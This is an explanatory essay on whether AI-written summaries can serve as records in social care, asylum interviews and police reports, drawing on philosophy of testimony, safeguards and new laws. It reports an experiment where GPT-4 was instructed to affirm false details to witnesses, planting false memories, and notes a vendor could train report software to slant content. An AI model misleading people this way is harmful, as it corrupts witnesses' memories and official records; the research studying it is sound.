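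By early 2026, 85 British local authorities were using AI transcription in social care, according to Ada Lovelace Institute research described by the charity CARE (2026). The research found benefits, but also reports of "gibberish" and of false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. Such a warning could change how everyone who reads the file treats the person, and it doesn't make the person's account more ordinary. The reports don't show how often such errors occur or whether they tend in one direction.

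The same research, reported in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* (Parker, 2026), found that social workers accept full responsibility for what the tools produce but disagree about how reliable the tools are. Some may therefore check their drafts much more carefully than others. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that the tools have real potential if staff do check the drafts, and could give social workers considerably more time with the people they support.

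AI notes can also contain things that a person missed. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues had four social workers in South Korea try a scribe called Care Fish for two weeks in the homes of older people. They said it made documentation more efficient by bringing up information they had missed in the interviews. A trial with four people can't establish an error rate, but it suggests that notes written from memory have gaps too.

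### Asylum interviews

The British Home Office uses a language model to summarize transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to more than 50 pages. The summary is meant to help officials get to know a case, not to replace the transcript. The tool is based on GPT-4o, now an old model, and went into full use in April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*.

In a 2024 pilot, specialists checked every AI-written summary of an asylum interview before officials saw it and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) does not say which errors they found, or whether these made applicants' accounts seem more or less credible. With the remaining summaries, officials reviewed transcripts an average of 23 minutes (32 percent) faster. Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality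 with and without the tool, but the specialists had already removed the faulty summaries.

Of the 26 officials who answered a survey, 77 percent said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, and six (23 percent) were not fully confident in the information. Byline Times (2025) cites a news report in which half of the officials who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. The official evaluation does not include that figure.

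The summaries in the pilot also had no references to the transcript, so an official who doubted a statement had to search for the original words. In April 2026, a member of parliament asked how the Home Office prevented inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching officials. The minister, Alex Norris, replied that officials must still read all the evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). But in the pilot, officials saved time on reviewing transcripts. If they did so by reading less closely, they would be less likely to notice something the summary had left out.

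## What would make a model's account fit to serve as a record?

An official who reads a summary of an asylum interview needs to know what this applicant said, which may differ from what applicants usually say. The summary can serve as a record only if it would have been different had the applicant said something different. Even a correct summary can fail this test, because the model might have written the same thing whatever the applicant said.

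### Would different words have produced a different document?

Suppose 100 office workers describe how they left a building during a fire alarm. Ninety-five say they took the nearest stairs. The other five describe something unusual, such as going back up to the fourth floor to fetch a ladder. A program that writes "took the nearest stairs" for everyone, regardless of the interviews, gets 95 accounts right. But none of its reports, even the correct ones, is evidence of what anyone said.

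A model that reads the interviews should do better, but its average accuracy can still mislead. Say it reports 99 percent of the ordinary accounts correctly and only 40 percent of the unusual ones, turning the rest of those into ordinary ones. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.96

or 96 percent. Yet three of the five unusual accounts have disappeared, and the reports that replaced them look like all the others.

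People often consult a record because something about the case is unusual or disputed. If half of the accounts that reach a court are unusual, the model's overall accuracy there is only about 70 percent, even though the model hasn't changed. Its average accuracy therefore overstates how reliable it is for the testimony that matters most.

One can test directly whether a summary depends on its transcript by changing a single remark and having the model summarize both versions. The summaries should differ where the transcripts do. Zahraei and colleagues used paired documents, which make a similar test, and every model did worse on claims that contradicted what it had learned. The medical note that recorded a thumb splint also fails the test, since it would have been the same if the clinician had never withdrawn the suggestion.

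The summaries should also stay the same where the transcripts do, but Rafi and colleagues got different notes from the same interview. It isn't enough for a summary to depend on the speaker's words, because a program that reversed every answer would meet that condition and still misreport every answer.

### Burge and Lackey on testimony

The philosopher Tyler Burge compares testimony with what he calls purely preservative memory. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains, this kind of memory keeps a belief together with its warrant, meaning whatever entitles the person to believe it. Someone working through a long proof, for example, can rely on the earlier steps without proving them again. Similarly, if a witness saw a van outside a bank and says so, a listener who believes her can acquire the same content, and what she saw still supports it.

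Burge also defends an Acceptance Principle, which gives people a right to accept what others present as true, without first proving that the speaker is reliable, unless they have reason to doubt it. He once argued that the resulting warrant could be independent of perception. But according to Graham's *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (2018), Burge had given this up by 2011 and accepted that the warrant always rests partly on hearing or reading the words.

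On this view, a model that retells a witness's account can pass on her warrant only where it preserves the content of what she said. If she doesn't mention the van's colour and the model writes "white van" because most vans are white, the colour isn't based on anything she saw, even if the van was white. The reader's right to take her word doesn't extend to it either.

Some philosophers doubt that even people meet Burge's standard. He set out the comparison with memory in *Content Preservation* (1993). A reply, *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998), criticizes his arguments that communication is purely preservative. If listeners always contribute something of their own, it may be too strict to demand that a model contribute nothing, but it would still be reasonable to demand that readers can identify what the model contributed.

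Jennifer Lackey focuses on whether a statement is reliable, safe and sensitive rather than on the speaker's mind. Roughly, a safe statement could not easily have been false, and a sensitive one would not have been made if it were false. Zimmerman (2008), reviewing her book *Learning from Words*, describes her example of a teacher who believes the biblical creation story on faith but teaches evolution accurately. The teacher's pupils can learn about evolution from her even though she doesn't believe what she tells them.

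This means it doesn't matter whether a model believes or understands anything. Burge's later view is also fairly tolerant, since he and several others require only the first speaker in a chain to know the fact at first hand, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. But on Lackey's view, we still have to ask which statement must be reliable. A summary that corrects a witness's date without noting the change is a better source about the event but a worse one about what the witness said. A record has to be reliable about the claim "she said it was Tuesday". Lackey's sensitivity condition is close to the dependence test when applied to that claim, since the summary should not include "Tuesday" unless she said it.

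Zimmerman raises an objection that also applies to accuracy figures for models. In another of Lackey's examples, Fred believes what Lucy says about birds because Helen, who is usually reliable, has recommended her as an expert, but Lucy is unreliable. Fred is following both a bad method (trusting Lucy about birds) and a good one (trusting the people Helen recommends), and it isn't obvious which should count. Similarly, the account of the ladder belongs both to a set of summaries that are 96 percent accurate and to a set that are 40 percent accurate. Someone who relies on it as a record needs the second figure, which vendors rarely publish and may be hard to estimate because unusual accounts are rare.

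Whether an account is fit to serve as a record also depends on its reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes Lackey's example of Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin told him. Lackey argues that Quinn doesn't gain knowledge even when Kevin is right, because no evidence would have changed Quinn's mind. A supervisor who approves every AI-written note without looking for mistakes is in much the same position.

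Both philosophers mainly discuss a speaker and a listener. *Mediated Testimony, or the Epistemology of Reporting the Words of Others*, by Claveau and Turbide, adds a third role, the mediator, who reports what the speaker conveyed and supplies cues about it. A model that writes a summary is a mediator, and its cues might include a quotation mark or a link to the recording. The philosopher Ted Mark discusses a broader task in a conference abstract published by UC Irvine (2026), arguing that language models can, at least in theory, reliably report what some speaker *would* say in response to a prompt. A good report of that kind could be useful, but it can't serve as a record, which has to contain what the speaker did say.

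### A chatbot interviewer that changed witnesses' memories

A model that talks to the speaker can also change what the speaker remembers. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people, who watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery.

After a short computer game, the participants were split into four groups of 50. The first group had no interview. The second filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false, such as that the robbers had arrived by car. The third answered the same questions from a chatbot that followed a script. The fourth answered them from a chatbot that also used GPT-4, now an old model, to comment on each answer.

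The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to reinforce the false details. If a participant accepted one, the chatbot replied that the answer agreed with the evidence and often elaborated on it. When one participant wasn't sure that any of the robbers had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match the records and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it.

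All four groups then answered questions about the five false details, and most participants answered them again a week later. The table shows the average share of these false details that people said they remembered.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with GPT-4 comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

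On the same day, the GPT-4 group had significantly more false memories than any other group, while the scripted chatbot and survey groups did not differ significantly from each other. The false feedback therefore seems to have done more harm than the use of a chatbot. The GPT-4 group was also about twice as confident in its false memories as the group without an interview (1.02 compared with 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 3).

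The researchers designed this AI interviewer to mislead, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary one has this effect. They had no human interviewer for comparison, and a police officer who gave the same feedback might have done as much damage or more. Some participants may simply have deferred to what they took to be a police system, although the effect was still there a week later in a separate survey.

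In the group without an interview, the share of false memories almost doubled within a week, which narrowed the gap with the GPT-4 group from about 26 to 16 percentage points. Chan and colleagues suggest that people confused what they had seen with what they had imagined or learned elsewhere. The first follow-up may have contributed, since everyone answered questions about the tattoo and the other false details.

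### Why a speaker's approval is a weak check

Asking people to confirm a summary of what they said can catch obvious errors, and the speaker is the best judge of matters such as a home address. But the check works only if the speaker notices that a detail is wrong, and the summary itself can make that less likely.

A polished summary can attribute a false detail to the speaker among many true ones. A witness who said she saw a man take a bag may read that he stole it, find this plausible and sign the summary. If she later remembers a theft because she read the summary, her testimony will agree with it, and a court may mistake that agreement for corroboration.

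Chan and colleagues did not test summaries, so this is an inference from their result and from older research on misleading questions. Researchers could test it by giving witnesses a summary of their own interview with one detail altered, then asking them a week later what they saw and what they had said in the interview.

Until then, an interviewer can take a simple precaution by asking the witness to go over the important points again in her own words before she reads any draft. If the two versions differ, the interviewer can play her the relevant part of the recording. Police officers face the same problem when they read an AI draft before writing down what they remember. Stanley (2026) notes in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that the ACLU warned in 2024 that such drafts could distort officers' own accounts.

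### Which safeguards work?

No single safeguard covers every kind of error. The table lists what each one costs and what it misses.

| Safeguard | Main costs | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the recording | Storage, risks to the speaker's privacy, time to listen | Whatever the recording didn't capture, and errors that nobody checks |
| Quoting word for word, with links to the source | Longer documents that are harder to skim | Omissions, misleading selection, mistakes in the transcript |
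| Marking inferences | Clutter, and effort to decide what counts as an inference | Inferences that the model presents as statements |
| Regenerating from the source | More computing, and the source has to be kept | Errors that the model makes even with the source |
| Comparing several outputs | Several runs, and someone to settle the differences | Errors that all the outputs share |
| Keeping the first draft | Some storage, and possible disclosure in court | Errors that were in the draft and survived editing |

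Keeping the recording comes first because the other checks depend on it. A recording passes the dependence test almost by definition, since different words would have produced different sounds. Researchers could find errors in medical notes and transcripts because they had the recordings or a full transcript. But a recording includes sounds that are irrelevant to the case and lacks some relevant information. In Heber City, Utah, an officer's camera picked up *The Princess and the Frog* from a television, and the AI-written report said that the officer had turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) describes this case and cites a police chief in Wyoming, who pointed out that a camera can't smell gunpowder or alcohol.

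The frog did little harm because anyone could see the mistake. SmarterArticles contrasts it with a report that a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he only reached "toward" it. That sentence would look normal in a police report and could justify a shooting. Errors that replace something unusual with something expected are the hardest to notice without the recording.

If an account quotes verbatim, a simple program can check whether the quoted words appear in the transcript, but not whether the quotation is fair. For example, a note could quote the clinician's proposal of a thumb splint word for word but leave out the "sorry" that followed. A link to the source also has to lead to the original words, because a link to a faulty note would only seem to confirm the error.

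The evidence for marking inferences is weaker. Labels would have helped readers of the interview notes that Rafi and colleagues studied, which mixed the author's statements with connections the model had made. But a model can only label inferences it recognizes, and the models that Liu and Zhao used as checkers accepted most of the unsupported notes. Labels from a model may therefore give readers too much confidence in the unlabeled sentences. Blank fields for missing information, like those in Axon's police drafts, partly avoid this problem by leaving the explanation to the officer.

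Better evidence supports going back to the source. When Jiang and colleagues used the original conversation to repair an assistant's notes, answers became more accurate. Regenerating each summary from the source also stops errors from accumulating over repeated rewrites, but it doesn't remove the errors a model makes even with the source available.

Comparing several outputs works well for finding random errors but poorly for finding systematic ones. Suppose a model leaves out a certain remark in 30 percent of its summaries. The chance that three independent summaries all omit it is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, so a reader who compares them will probably find it. If the model always leaves out the remark because it seems irrelevant or strange, a hundred summaries will be no better than one. The dependence test is meant to find this kind of error. Using different products helps only if they fail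 in different ways. The five medical scribes that Anderson and colleagues tested often did, but in another study two scribes both recorded a denial that the patient had never made.

The models' outputs must also be independent of one another. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) tested whether 13 models would adopt false memories from other models in a group, and none fully resisted. GPT-5's error rate from this influence was 31 percent in the short term but less than 2 percent in the longer-term test. Models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to keep the false memories. A model that reviews a summary should therefore read the source before it reads other models' versions.

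Keeping the first draft lets readers see what the model wrote and what a person changed, but only the recording can show which version is right.

The safest arrangement is to treat the recording as the record and the model's account as a guide to it, with links that make important passages quick to check. Checking takes up some of the time that summaries save. To save time, an organization could require checks only for statements that affect a decision, but somebody would still have to search the recording for important remarks the summary omitted.

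### What the law requires of AI-written police reports

A few American states have begun to regulate AI-written police reports. Utah was the first to require police to disclose that they had used AI, and California became the second in October 2025, according to Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI written police reports spur states regulate emerging practice*. California's law goes further than disclosure. The text in Counsel Stack's *California § 13663* (2025) imposes these main duties on police agencies:

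- The report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it.
- The officer must sign the report to confirm having reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first draft, meaning the first version written solely by AI, for as long as it keeps the final report.
- For the same period, it must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video or audio it drew on.

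The law also counts only the signed report, not the draft, as the officer's statement. A lawyer therefore can't treat the software's draft as something the officer said, but it can still help show where an error came from.

A good reason to require disclosure is that readers can't reliably recognize AI-written reports. SmarterArticles describes a 2026 study by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues in which 92 police supervisors assessed 80 reports without knowing that 20 of them had been written with the help of Axon's Draft One. The supervisors had approved reports for an average of almost 22 years, but they did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted ones. They did rate those reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

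Naming the program may also help readers look for a vendor's influence. Stanley points out that a company selling both report-writing software and other police technology has an interest in what the reports say about that technology. It could train its AI to leave out the use of its products or to present them favourably. Comparing several drafts from the same company's software would not reveal this.

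The officer's signature is a weaker protection because it can't show how carefully the officer read the report. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, relying too much on AI could lead officers to review reports less critically. The law also doesn't require reports to mark which sentences came from AI, though comparing a report with its first draft would reveal most of them.

A more serious gap is that the section requires agencies to identify the footage but not to keep it for as long as the report. Other rules may require that, but if the footage is gone, the audit trail refers to evidence nobody can consult. The law's definition of AI covers software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not apply to an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot. EFF calls the law a good first step and hopes other states will pass stronger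 ones.

Elsewhere, the rules may depend on local officials. In November 2026, Grigg reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* that the county attorney's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, had emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use. In Wyoming, several departments are testing software that drafts police reports, but according to SmarterArticles, no law specifically requires them to disclose its use or keep the original draft. A defendant there might never learn that a model wrote the first version of the report.
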